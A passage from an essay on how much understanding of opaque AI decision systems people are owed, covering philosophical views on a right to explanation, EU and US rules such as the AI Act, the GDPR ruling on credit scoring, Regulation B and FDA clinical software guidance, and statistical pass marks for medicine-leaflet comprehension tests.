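People need these abilities most when they deal with powerful institutions they cannot reasonably avoid. In 2009, for example, Washington, D.C. introduced a complicated, secret model for evaluating teachers, and the school system used the results to decide whom to fire. The fired teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs, so they could not effectively contest the decisions or learn what they should have done differently.

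Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that people need more than evidence that something has gone wrong. Several employers rejected Behm for low-skill jobs after he took personality tests. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, realised that this might be discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants do not have a lawyer in the family, and they would need to hear why the employers thought the test was relevant before they could see what was wrong with it.

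On Vredenburgh's account, people have a right to something only if it protects an important and common interest, protects it better than the alternatives do, and imposes only a tolerable burden. A burden is tolerable if the policy that imposes it can be justified to each person, so that nobody could reasonably reject it. So on her view, institutions do not have to explain their decisions if doing so would impose an intolerable burden.

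She therefore sets the required level quite low. Decision makers owe people a general description of the rules, and either the reasons for them or information about how to meet them. They need not explain every detail of an individual decision. Her example is an Australian program for detecting welfare fraud, which spread people's yearly income evenly over the year and so wrongly concluded that many seasonal workers had been overpaid. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct these mistakes without knowing in detail how the program handled their own case.

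Vredenburgh would also keep the effort expected of applicants low, because people have other things to do than study the institutions that affect them. Where the rules are too complicated, she wants institutions to provide free experts, much as a caseworker can tell someone which signature is missing from a welfare form.

Someone who accepts this argument will object to the lender's calculation for two reasons. The first is that it adds up gains and losses across different people. An expected loss of €2 per decision might mean that one applicant in a thousand loses €2,000, and the money the lender saves on the other 999 doesn't compensate her. On Vredenburgh's approach, we have to compare her complaint with that of each person who would bear the cost of helping her, and a bank that would lose only a few euros per decision has a weak complaint.

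The other reason is that the calculation includes only errors. The table records no loss for an applicant whom the model *correctly* rejects, but she still needs to know what to change before she applies again.

The argument allows the threshold to vary somewhat. Vredenburgh treats credit as something people are entitled to on fair terms, and thinks that rejected applicants need more personal explanations in a society where poorer people depend on loans for their education. They would need less personal ones if the government made banks use several scoring models, because failing to meet one set of criteria would then matter less. For high-stakes decisions about harms or entitlements, she would forbid opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to meet the rules.

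### Is there a right to an explanation?

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation, because explanations are usually superfluous, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to achieve what their supporters want. They accept that an explanation may sometimes be the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, also doubts that automated systems can provide the kind of explanation people want, and recommends evaluating them by their outcomes instead.

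The point about rare cases is a good one if explanations are only for catching bad decisions. A regulator with data on thousands of applicants will often find discrimination that no single applicant could detect from her letter. But people need information for planning much more often, since almost anyone a bank rejects might want to apply again. Critics of the right to an explanation could reply that banks can help these applicants by publishing their criteria in advance. That works for simple criteria, but it is difficult when a large model has learned its criteria from data and nobody can state them briefly.

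Vredenburgh's idea of a tolerable cost is vaguer. She argues that the cost cannot be unbearable because several legal systems already require explanations of some kind. That may show that 50 cents is tolerable, but not whether €3 or €40 would be. Anyone who uses her argument to set a threshold still has to decide what cost is too high.

*What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) argues that people who make decisions about others owe them proper consideration, which involves both what the decision makers know and what they do. On this view, using an automated system can violate this duty, and this counts heavily against opaque systems. If this is right, then even when the applicant understands her letter, the lender's staff may need to understand the model well enough to be sure they have considered her properly.

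### Models that are understandable by design

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a more radical proposal in a 2019 article. She argued that, for high-stakes decisions, people should stop trying to explain black boxes and instead build models that they can understand directly. One rule she suggested would bar the use of a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an understandable model performs equally well.

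Rudin objected mainly to explanations that approximate a complicated model with a simpler one. If the simple model always gave the same answers for the same reasons, we could use it instead. If it sometimes differs, some of the explanations are wrong. She also argued that simple models are often just as accurate as complicated ones, especially when the data consist of meaningful facts such as a person's age or number of previous arrests.

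A medical case that Sullivan discusses strongly supports this approach. Researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. A neural network made the most accurate predictions. But when researchers trained a more understandable model on the same data, they saw that it gave patients with asthma a very low risk of death. It did so because hospitals had put these patients straight into intensive care, where treatment kept them alive. Sending them home could have killed them. The researchers suspected that the network had learned the same pattern, so they did not use it.

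However, people who choose an understandable model still need a threshold, because they have to decide which models are understandable enough. Páez notes that a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact network, so a rule that allowed every tree and banned every network would let some very opaque models through.

Rudin's suggested rule applies only if the understandable model performs as well as the black box, which leaves open what to do when it is less accurate. If a black box would correctly diagnose ten more patients in every thousand, a hospital that refused to use it would put those patients at risk for the sake of understanding. According to Nyrup and Robinson, the philosopher Alex John London rejected general demands for explainable medical AI for this reason.

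### Can good test results replace understanding?

London also argued that doctors have often treated patients successfully without understanding how the treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. He thinks doctors should care more about whether careful tests show that a treatment or model works than about whether anyone can explain it.

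Durán and Formanek, who defined opacity by whether someone can survey every step of a process, developed a theory of this kind for computer simulations. They call it *computational reliabilism*. Roughly, someone is justified in believing the result of a simulation if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning one that produces trustworthy results most of the time. She does not have to survey its steps. Durán and Formanek describe four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

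1. Modellers have checked that it solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements.
2. Different models, or versions of a model with different assumptions, give similar results.
3. People have a record of how often similar methods have succeeded or failed.
4. Experts have used their knowledge to build the simulation and assess its results.

On this view, the threshold for understanding a model's outputs could be very low, or there might be none, if the evidence of reliability is good enough. The view is attractive because people can often provide such evidence. Climate scientists can't survey every step of a simulation like HadCM3, but they can compare its results with the actual climate.

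The pneumonia case is a problem for reliabilists, though. The neural network made accurate predictions about patients in the data, all of whom had received hospital treatment. But the hospitals wanted to know what would happen if they sent people home, and the network was not a reliable guide to that. Testing it on more data of the same kind would not have revealed the mistake. Somebody had to understand that the patients with asthma were surviving because of their treatment.

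A reliabilist can answer that this was a bad test, since it did not measure what hospitals wanted to know. That is right, but it shows that people still have to understand what the tests measured and whether the model's new task is similar enough to what was tested. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, think neither high accuracy nor an explanation of each decision is enough for the doctors who use these systems.

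Nyrup and Robinson describe a study in which a team built a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to an infection. The team found that clinicians had little interest in what had caused the condition, because the treatment was the same whatever the cause. They did want to know what data the model used, how its makers had tested it and which decisions it was designed to support. A hospital could therefore set a low threshold for understanding individual outputs and a higher one for understanding the tests.

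But tested reliability helps the lender's rejected applicant much less. She may believe the model is right about 95% of applicants and still not know whether she is one of the other 5% or what to do next.

### Should AI meet the same standard as people?

Human decisions can be opaque too. A loan officer may honestly say that she turned an applicant down because of his income, when in fact his accent influenced her. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2018 that it would be a double standard to demand much more transparency from AI. When we ask people to explain their decisions, we want their reasons, not a description of what happened in their brains. Zerilli and colleagues think similar explanations should usually be enough from a machine.

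This is a useful check on unreasonable demands. If a bank would let an officer reject an applicant after a ten-minute interview with a two-sentence explanation, it is hard to see why the bank should have to account for every weight in a model that does the same job. Karlan and Kugelberg make the related complaint that supporters of a right to explanation have no good reason to demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for comparable decisions in science policy.

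But human beings do not all have to meet one standard. A judge may have to write a long opinion, while a jury can often convict without giving reasons. To treat AI like people, we have to decide which people to compare it with and why a judge should explain more than a jury. The comparison can expose an inconsistency, but we could remove it either by asking less of machines or by asking more of human decision makers. Vredenburgh's argument applies to both, since an applicant needs to know how to qualify for a loan whether a person or a program turned her down.

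There may also be good reasons to treat programs and people differently. For example, an explanation may be easier to get from a program. Vredenburgh argues that because computer scientists have methods for finding out which criteria a program used, the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people. This argument holds only if the methods are accurate, and they often are not for large models.

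Another reason is scale. A loan officer who dislikes foreign applicants will treat perhaps a few hundred of them unfairly, and an applicant she rejects might do better with another officer. If every branch of the bank uses the same model and that model has a similar bias, it affects all the bank's foreign applicants, and going to another branch won't help them. It therefore makes sense to spend more on understanding the model than on understanding any one officer. This is a reason to demand a more thorough audit, but not necessarily a more detailed letter to each applicant than an officer would have written.

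Zednik criticises Zerilli and colleagues for a different reason. He says they deny that opacity stops anyone except a system's developers from doing their jobs, and overlook how many kinds of people have to deal with these systems. An examiner looking for discrimination cannot do her job if she gets only the sort of explanation that would satisfy a customer.

*Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a political response to the charge of a double standard. On this view, AI must be explainable in high-stakes cases to be legitimate. This seems most convincing for public authorities, which have power over people who never agreed to deal with them. It applies less clearly to a hospital whose patients can ask for another doctor.

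### Would anyone need to understand a perfect model?

Suppose the lender's model never made a mistake, so that everyone it approved repaid the loan and everyone it rejected would have defaulted. The expected loss from errors would be zero, so the lender's calculation would not justify spending anything on explanations. Someone who thinks tested reliability can replace understanding could accept this, and so could someone who wants simple models only because their mistakes are easier to find.

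Even if a model predicted perfectly who will repay a loan, Vredenburgh's concern would remain, because rejected applicants would still want to know how to qualify next year and have an interest in influencing the rules. The model could also use a rule that many people consider unfair. Sullivan compares two models that both use a person's address, one to help doctors choose patients for extra cancer screening and the other to help judges decide on parole. A patient can accept that people in her area have a higher risk of cancer, but a prisoner can reasonably object that his neighbours' behaviour is no reason to keep him in prison, even if the statistics are correct.

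Khalili (2023), in *Against the opacity, and for a qualitative understanding, of artificially intelligent technologies*, adds a reason that concerns people's characters. He argues that opaque systems suit users who don't care why a decision was made, and that relying on these systems discourages people from asking. Over time, people may become worse at noticing what matters morally, even if all the decisions are right. Khalili does not say how much understanding people need to prevent this, beyond a grasp of how the technology will affect their lives. He also gives no evidence that people who use opaque systems become less thoughtful.

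Khalili rejects the stronger view, which he attributes to Nathan Colaner, that explanations can be valuable in themselves. An explanation that helps terrorists plan an attack is not good just because they understand more. So someone can believe that understanding is valuable only as a means to other things and still think it has uses besides catching errors.

The positions really disagree on this point. Those who say that the purpose should decide where the threshold lies can take either side, because catching errors and planning one's life are both purposes. Those who want to treat AI like people also have to explain why we ask people for their reasons.

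If understanding matters only for catching errors, experiments could settle much of the argument. The lender could give different explanations to different groups of loan officers, count the errors each group missed, and stop paying for more detail when it cost more than it saved. If understanding also matters for planning, the lender would also have to test whether rejected applicants can say what would have got them the loan, because an audit that applicants never read might keep errors very low even if none of them could answer.

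## Where do laws and standards for AI set the threshold?

Some laws in the European Union and the United States require that someone be able to understand an AI system or a decision it helped to make. Lawmakers had to set these thresholds of understanding without waiting for experiments on what applicants and loan officers can learn. To compare the rules, we can ask who has to understand, what they have to understand and for which task, how much effort they may have to make, and who checks. The first three questions correspond to the reference reader, the required level and the effort allowance, which we need for any yes-or-no verdict on opacity.

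### "Sufficiently transparent" for the organisation that uses it

The EU's AI Act sets detailed requirements for *high-risk* systems, such as programs that assess whether people are creditworthy. Article 13 requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, to make the operation of high-risk systems "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (European Commission, *Article 13*, text as it stood on 27 July 2026). A deployer is the person or body that uses the system under its own authority. If a bank buys a credit-scoring program, the bank is the deployer, and Article 13 gives the applicant no rights.

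Article 13 ties "sufficiently" to the task of interpreting the output, which makes the requirement more definite. A scoring program fails it if a bank cannot tell whether a score of 0.794 means a high or a low risk. The article also requires an "appropriate type and degree of transparency" to help providers and deployers carry out certain other duties under the Act. For example, deployers must monitor a high-risk system while they use it and assign its oversight to competent, trained people. A bank therefore needs to know enough about its scoring program to notice when something goes wrong.

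Providers must also supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy in tests, what could reduce that accuracy, its known risks, how people should oversee it, and what hardware and maintenance it needs. A company could provide most of this for a network that nobody understands. The items most relevant to understanding *why* a system produced an output are conditional. Providers must describe the system's ability to supply information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose system has no such ability seems to have nothing to describe, although it must still meet the general design requirement.

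The instructions must be both concise and complete, and these aims conflict when a system is complicated. Article 13 sets no limit on how long a deployer may have to spend on them.

It is also unclear who inside the bank has to understand the scoring program. In an invented example from earlier, an engineer needed 20 hours of study to explain such a program's surprising decisions, and a loan officer needed 90. The bank could meet the requirement far more easily if only one engineer had to understand the program than if every loan officer did. For most high-risk systems, including credit scoring, the provider first judges for itself whether it has complied, and national authorities can check later.

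These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that took effect on 27 July 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I, which covers products that already have their own EU safety laws.

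Article 50 contains other transparency duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain them. One of them requires providers to mark synthetic pictures, sound and text. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, notes that providers of systems already on the market by 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to do this. People can learn from a label that a picture came from an AI system, but the label doesn't help them understand the system.

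### A phone contract for ten euros a month

Rejected applicants get their rights mainly from another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). When a company makes a significant decision about someone purely by automated means, Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In the leading case on what this means, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because a credit agency had used an automated assessment and found that her finances were not good enough.

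The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, to explain the logic of its scoring to CK. The agency had given her a score and told her that certain social and demographic facts had equal weight. It argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. The information was also puzzling, because the score it gave her suggested her credit was very good.

In October 2019, an Austrian federal court held that the agency had not explained enough. But the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that decision, thought the agency had already done its duty. CK went to court again, and the judges in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought she needed at least four things:

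- the personal data that the agency had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value she had received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, how much information is "meaningful". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access, and it must let them understand which of their data the company used. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is concise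 and intelligible enough. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining its decision.

The judges based this standard on the purpose of the information. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people can give their view of an automated decision and contest it, which is hard to do if they don't know the reasons. In its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union describes the test as whether the person can understand and challenge the decision.

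This is closer to Beisbart's view of opacity than to Humphreys's. If CK received a list of every step, she might know all the relevant elements of the calculation, as Beisbart's Susan did, and still not understand why she had failed. The Court also suggested that the Vienna judges could decide it is enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. For instance, the agency might tell her that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years longer. This resembles one of the abilities on Hills's list.

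Finding the smallest change that would reverse a large neural network's decision can be very hard, even for a computer. But the Court did not require the smallest change, so a company could try several changes and report the results. However, the company would choose which changes to try. CK might learn that a longer stay at her address would have helped, but not that a different postcode would have helped more, and the postcode might be the better ground for a complaint.

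### What happens to the secret parts

The Court also ruled that when a company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian law generally refused people access if it would endanger a trade secret. The Court ruled that this was incompatible with the GDPR, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

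Two people reading about the same decision can therefore have very different thresholds. CK is entitled to a short explanation that she can follow without training. A judge has more time and can appoint an expert, so the formula and the table of values may be useful to her. Vredenburgh's argument for a right to explanation leads to a similar division of labour.

### Decisions in which a person takes part

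Article 15(1)(h) applies mainly to decisions that involve only automated processing. In an earlier case, SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. But if a loan officer treats the score as one consideration among several, her decision may not be covered.

Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of this gap. When a deployer uses the output of a high-risk system to make a decision about someone, she can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must seriously affect her, and she must think it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers nearly all the uses in Annex III, but only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

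Articles 13 and 86 are only loosely connected, even though a bank can hardly explain those elements if its own staff do not understand the program. Article 13 links the appropriate degree of transparency to the duties in one section of the Act, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. A provider could therefore argue that its program is transparent enough for a bank to use, even if the bank cannot explain the results to customers. A court could answer that a bank does not use a score appropriately unless it can explain the decision, but no court has been able to rule on this because Article 13 does not apply yet.

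### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have long had to give reasons when they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an applicant must either give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying only that she did not meet the required score or the lender's internal standards is not enough. The official commentary on the regulation says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

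That commentary requires a lender to name the factors that actually counted against the applicant, but not to explain how or why they did. The lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. It must name a factor even if the applicant cannot see how that factor relates to repaying a loan.

The bank in the earlier example approves anyone with at least 6 points. Ben has only 3, from savings (2 points) and a guarantor (1 point), so the bank rejects him. A notice that lists "income" and "employment" gives the true reasons, but it leaves out that a steady job alone would give him the 3 points he lacks, so he may think he has to improve both. He would learn this from the kind of explanation that the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested.

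Regulation B requires less understanding than the European ruling, but it is easier to apply. A regulator can check whether the bank named the right factors by comparing the notice with the scores. It is much harder to judge whether an explanation is intelligible enough for Ben to contest the decision.

### Medical software that a doctor can check

American law on medical software uses a degree of understandability to decide which legal category a program belongs to. Since December 2016, it has exempted some programs that advise doctors from the rules for medical devices. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, set out the four criteria that a program has to meet:

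1. It is not meant to analyse medical images or certain kinds of signals and patterns, such as the readings of a continuous glucose monitor.
2. It is meant to display, analyse or print medical information.
3. It is meant to support a health professional's decisions or give her recommendations.
4. It is meant to let her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely mainly on them.

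The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it applies these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). This guidance is not binding, but the criteria are part of an Act of Congress. The FDA published a revised version on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing in plain language which data the program needs, how it works in general, which data they developed it on and how well it did in clinical studies. The program should also give the doctor relevant facts about the individual patient and point out missing or unexpected data. These recommendations apply however complex the program is and whether or not it is secret. To avoid overloading the doctor, developers should put the most important information first and make further detail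 available. This is also a sensible way to handle the conflict in Article 13, which requires instructions to be both concise and complete.

Two of the FDA's example programs are nearly identical except for what the doctor can see. Both search a database of clinical studies for treatments that suit a patient and list them in order of priority. Neither is for urgent decisions.

| | Program for cancer drugs | Program for depression treatments |
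|---|---|---|
| **Full reports of the studies** | Available to the doctor | Not available |
| **Studies closest to this patient's case** | Identified | Not identified |
| **Warnings from the official drug labels** | Shown | Not shown |
| **Legal category** | Not a device | Device |

The two programs could calculate in the same way. They might be equally opaque on Beisbart's definition, which assumes that readers already know how a program works. The developer of the depression program could probably move it into the other category by publishing the reports and adding some information to the screen.

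A third example shows that a general description is not enough. A program trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics suggests what to do after a patient's annual mammogram. Doctors know this, but they do not know exactly which facts from the patient's record it uses, whether the training cases resemble their own patients, or which variables most influenced a recommendation. The FDA therefore counts the program as a device.

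### How urgency changes the category

The FDA thinks that a program for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review its reasons. This affects how it treats programs that predict a patient's risk of heart trouble from her weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such a program, even though it strictly fails the third criterion by giving a single result instead of several options. But if the same kind of program predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, the FDA does regulate it as a device.

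The explanation could be equally clear in both cases and the doctor equally skilled, but she has less time in one of them. So the rule works like Schliesser's definition, under which opacity depends on the time available for a decision.

The FDA covered urgency under the third criterion in its 2022 guidance and moved it to the fourth in 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the overall approach to urgent decisions remains the same. But urgency fits better under the fourth criterion, because it affects whether a doctor can review a recommendation, not whether the program makes one.

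A program that fails the test is still legal, but it becomes subject to the FDA's rules for devices, and for many devices the manufacturer has to satisfy the FDA before selling them. This is a reasonable compromise between those who demand understanding and those who would accept reliable test results. Doctors are responsible for checking a recommendation when they can review the reasons for it, and the regulator takes a larger part in the checking when they can't.

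The compromise works only if doctors check the software's advice. The fourth criterion concerns what the software is *intended* to make possible, and the FDA says only that developers may need to test it on users "in some cases". The FDA also warns of *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions. In the experiments on flat prices, seeing a model's weights did not help people catch its mistakes. A program could therefore supply everything on the FDA's list and most doctors could still follow its advice without much thought.

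Under this rule, if software gives recommendations to patients or their carers, the FDA treats it as a device, however easy it is to understand.

### Levels without a required level

IEEE 7001, a voluntary 2021 standard from an international engineers' association, grades transparency in numbered levels. It has separate scales for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each scale starts at 0, for no transparency, and can go up to 5.

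For users, level 1 requires something like a manual with examples of what the system will do. Level 2 requires interactive training material. At level 3, the user can ask the system why it has just done something, and at level 4 she can also ask what it would do in another situation. At level 5, the system explains its behavior continuously and adapts the explanation to her needs.

The step from level 3 to level 4 resembles the step from knowing why to understanding why. But the levels describe a system's features, and a user may still be unable to follow the answers it gives. The standard does not require any particular level. A hospital buying a robot can ask for level 4 for nurses and level 2 for visitors, but it has to find its own reasons for that choice.

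European standards may eventually make Article 13 more specific. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting standards to support the AI Act, including prEN 18229-1, which covers record-keeping, transparency and human oversight. If the Commission accepts a finished standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will presume that systems that follow it meet the requirements it covers. The lack of finished standards was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing to postpone the high-risk duties.

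Such a standard could specify how a provider should test whether deployers understand an output, or it could just list the documents a provider needs to write. If it only listed documents, "sufficiently transparent" would in practice mean "sufficiently documented". Providers could still show compliance in some other way, so even a precise number in a standard would not be a legal minimum.

### The rules side by side

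| Rule | Who has to understand | What they have to be able to do | Effort they may have to make | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Act, Article 13** | The deployer | Interpret outputs and use them appropriately | Not stated, but instructions must be concise and comprehensible | Usually the provider first, then national authorities |
| **AI Act, Article 86** | The person affected | Understand the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not stated, but explanations must be clear | National authorities, if she complains |
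| **GDPR, Article 15(1)(h)** | The person affected | Understand the decision well enough to contest it | Little, since the explanation must be concise and easy to follow | Data protection authorities and courts |
| **Regulation B** | The applicant | Know the principal reasons for the refusal | Very little | Regulators and courts |
| **FDA's fourth criterion** | A health professional | Review the basis for a recommendation and use her own judgement | The time she has before deciding, given her training | The developer first, then the FDA |
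| **IEEE 7001** | Five audiences, each with its own scale | Depends on the level chosen | Not stated | Whoever assesses the system |

The rules are clearest about the reader, fairly clear about the task, and vaguest about effort. None of them specifies how many minutes or hours the task may take, or how many readers have to succeed. For example, the GDPR does not settle whether a bank has explained its decisions if its letter is clear to six applicants out of ten.

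### Are words like "sufficiently" empty?

One could object that a law requiring "sufficient" transparency only obliges companies to be as transparent as they should be. Everyone can agree to that and still disagree about whether any particular system is transparent enough.

CK's case supports this objection. The City of Vienna and a federal court disagreed about whether the same information from the agency was enough. The expert then proposed disclosing the formula, but the Court of Justice ruled that a complex formula would not be enough by itself. Few people would go through all this for a phone contract, especially since more than five years passed between the federal court's decision and that ruling, and the case still had to go back to Vienna.

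The word "meaningful" was not much help. The Court compared the GDPR's language versions and found that the word used suggests useful information in Dutch and Portuguese, relevant information in Romanian, and important information in Spanish and Polish. In English and German, it can mean either that people can understand the information or that the information has some value. The Court treated all these meanings as complementary.

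American lawyers have a similar complaint about the FDA. Covington notes that the agency still has not explained when a decision counts as "time-critical", which leaves companies uncertain. The National Law Review adds that the term could cover many situations in health care.

Defenders of open-ended wording can reply that a single number would not suit every case. Article 13 covers systems for credit scoring, recruitment and border control. If it gave every deployer 30 hours to learn to interpret a system's outputs, that might be far too long for a small employer that uses a system once a year, and too short for an agency that uses one to decide thousands of asylum cases. A fixed number would also encourage providers to make the test easy instead of making the system easy to understand.

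They can also point out that these words exclude some things. After the ruling in CK's case, a company cannot just send an applicant its formula or describe every step, and it cannot refuse to explain because the calculation is too complicated. The Court could rule these out because it knew the explanation was meant to let the applicant contest the decision, and that purpose gives "sufficient" most of its content.

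Examples can narrow a vague term further, as the FDA's do for "time-critical". A program that predicts heart trouble within the next 24 hours counts as time-critical. A program that doctors use to plan a lung transplant, by estimating the patient's risk of dying within 90 days of it, does not. Anyone whose program resembles one of these can tell roughly whether it counts. MacFarlane thinks speakers narrow the meaning of "large" in the same way, without ever choosing an exact size. The examples help less with a program that predicts what will happen next week.

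The objection is right about part of these rules. We can work out from an explanation's purpose what a reader must be able to do, but not how many hours are reasonable or how many readers may fail. Regulators could set those numbers separately for each use, as some do for comprehension in other fields, without writing a single number for all AI systems into the law.

The harm from this vagueness also depends on who has to resolve it first. Under Article 13, that will usually be the provider, which saves money if it decides that its system is already transparent enough. Under the GDPR, a company can give a poor explanation and wait to see whether anyone complains. A developer of medical software also judges its own product first, but if it wrongly decides that doctors can review the program's reasons, it may be selling a medical device without following the rules for one. It therefore has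 some reason to be cautious about borderline cases, or to ask the FDA before selling.

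## How do other fields set a pass mark for comprehension?

Regulators of medicines, safety symbols and insurance policies also have to decide when something is understandable enough, and many have set numerical thresholds. Most of their tests involve people. Some American insurance laws instead apply a formula to the text, which is cheaper but gives much weaker evidence that people understand it.

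### Medicine leaflets in the EU

Medicines sold in the EU normally come with a leaflet. EU law requires the leaflet to be clear enough for patients to "act appropriately", with a health professional's help if necessary, and requires companies to consult patients about it. The law does not prescribe a method, but the European Commission's *Guideline on the Readability of the Labelling and Package Leaflet* (2009) describes an acceptable one. *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the package leaflet* (2026), from the Croatian medicines agency HALMED, still refers companies to this guideline.

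An interviewer tests at least 20 people, one at a time. They should resemble the patients who will take the medicine or the carers who will give it. The company leaves out doctors, nurses and pharmacists, and tries to include people who find written information difficult. The interviewer usually asks 12 to 15 questions, worded differently from the leaflet so that nobody can answer by matching words. For each question, the person has to find the information, explain it in their own words and say what they would do. Each interview should take no more than 45 minutes.

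A company passes the test if 90% of the participants find the information and 90% of those show that they understand it. That is 81% of all participants (0.9 × 0.9), which the European Commission translates into 16 people out of 20. Each question must reach this mark separately, although different people may fail different questions. Good answers about storing the tablets therefore cannot make up for bad answers about an overdose.

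The British *User Testing Policy on Patient Information Leaflets for Parallel Importers* also requires each question to pass separately. One sample question is what you would do if you had started taking the tablets and noticed unusual aches in your legs.

### How much can 20 people show?

Suppose that a share p of all patients would answer a certain question correctly. If the company picks 20 patients at random, the chance that exactly k of them succeed is

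C(20, k) × p<sup>k</sup> × (1 − p)<sup>20 − k</sup>,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 20. To find the chance of passing, we add up the results for k = 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20. If p is 0.8, these are 21.8%, 20.5%, 13.7%, 5.8% and 1.2%, which makes 63%. The table also shows what would happen with ten times as many people and the same pass mark of 80%.

| Patients who would answer correctly | Chance that at least 16 of 20 do | Chance that at least 160 of 200 do |
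|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 63% | 54% |
| 90% | 96% | Almost 100% |

A leaflet that only 70% of patients understand passes the test about one time in four, and one that 80% understand fails more than a third of the time. A test with 200 people would almost always fail the first leaflet, but the result for a leaflet exactly at the pass mark is unpredictable even in a very large test.

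These figures are for one question. If there are 15 questions and 90% of patients would get each one right, the leaflet's chance of passing on all 15 is only about 52%, assuming the results are independent. The real chance should be higher, since the results probably aren't independent and someone who understands one part of a leaflet is more likely to understand the rest.

The order of testing can also help a weak leaflet pass. The European Commission suggests that companies repeat the test until they get satisfactory results from ten people, and then test ten more. Suppose a company counts eight out of ten as satisfactory and keeps testing new groups of ten without changing the leaflet. Once a group succeeds, a leaflet that 70% of patients understand has about a 50% chance of reaching 16 out of 20 across that group and the next, compared with 24% in a single test of 20 people. However,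 companies are supposed to fix problems between rounds, and the Commission describes the test as a tool for developing leaflets. The test is better at finding confusing sentences than at measuring how many patients a leaflet would confuse.

### Labels for drugs sold without a prescription

American law requires a drug's label to be worded so that "the ordinary individual" is likely to read and understand it under the usual conditions of buying and using the drug. This specifies a reference reader and, roughly, how much effort that reader is expected to make, because few customers will spend long reading a label in a shop. For non-prescription drugs, the regulations add that the ordinary individual includes people of low comprehension.

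Under the FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010), a company decides in advance which messages on its label are most important and what share of people should understand each of them. The target varies with the message's clinical significance, so a warning about a deadly interaction should have a higher target than one about mild drowsiness. General advice, such as to keep eating healthily, needs no target.

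The FDA also takes account of chance. It recommends that a label pass only if the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval is above the target. This interval is a range of values for the whole population that are reasonably compatible with the test results. For example, suppose the target is 85% and 90% of the people in a test understand the warning:

- If the company tested 100 people, the interval starts at about 82%, so the label fails.
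- If it tested 400 people, the interval starts at about 87%, so the label passes.

With only 20 people, even a perfect score would not be enough, because the interval would start at about 83%.

The two methods therefore treat borderline cases differently. A leaflet that 80% of patients understand has a 63% chance of passing a question in the European test. A label that exactly meets the FDA's comprehension target has only about a 2.5% chance of passing. The American method protects customers from unclear labels but will reject more labels that are good enough, unless companies pay for large studies.

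The FDA wants studies of drug labels to include enough people with low literacy to see how well they do as a group. Otherwise, a label could reach its target because good readers understood it, even if most poor readers did not. The FDA also recommends asking people to apply what they have read, for example by asking whether it is okay for a pregnant woman to take the drug. Since someone who guesses has a 50% chance of being right, the interviewer should also ask for the reason.

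The FDA warns that these studies do not predict how people will behave. A customer may answer the question about Sally correctly and then take the drug while pregnant. Companies have to study actual use separately.

### Symbols that people dangerously misread

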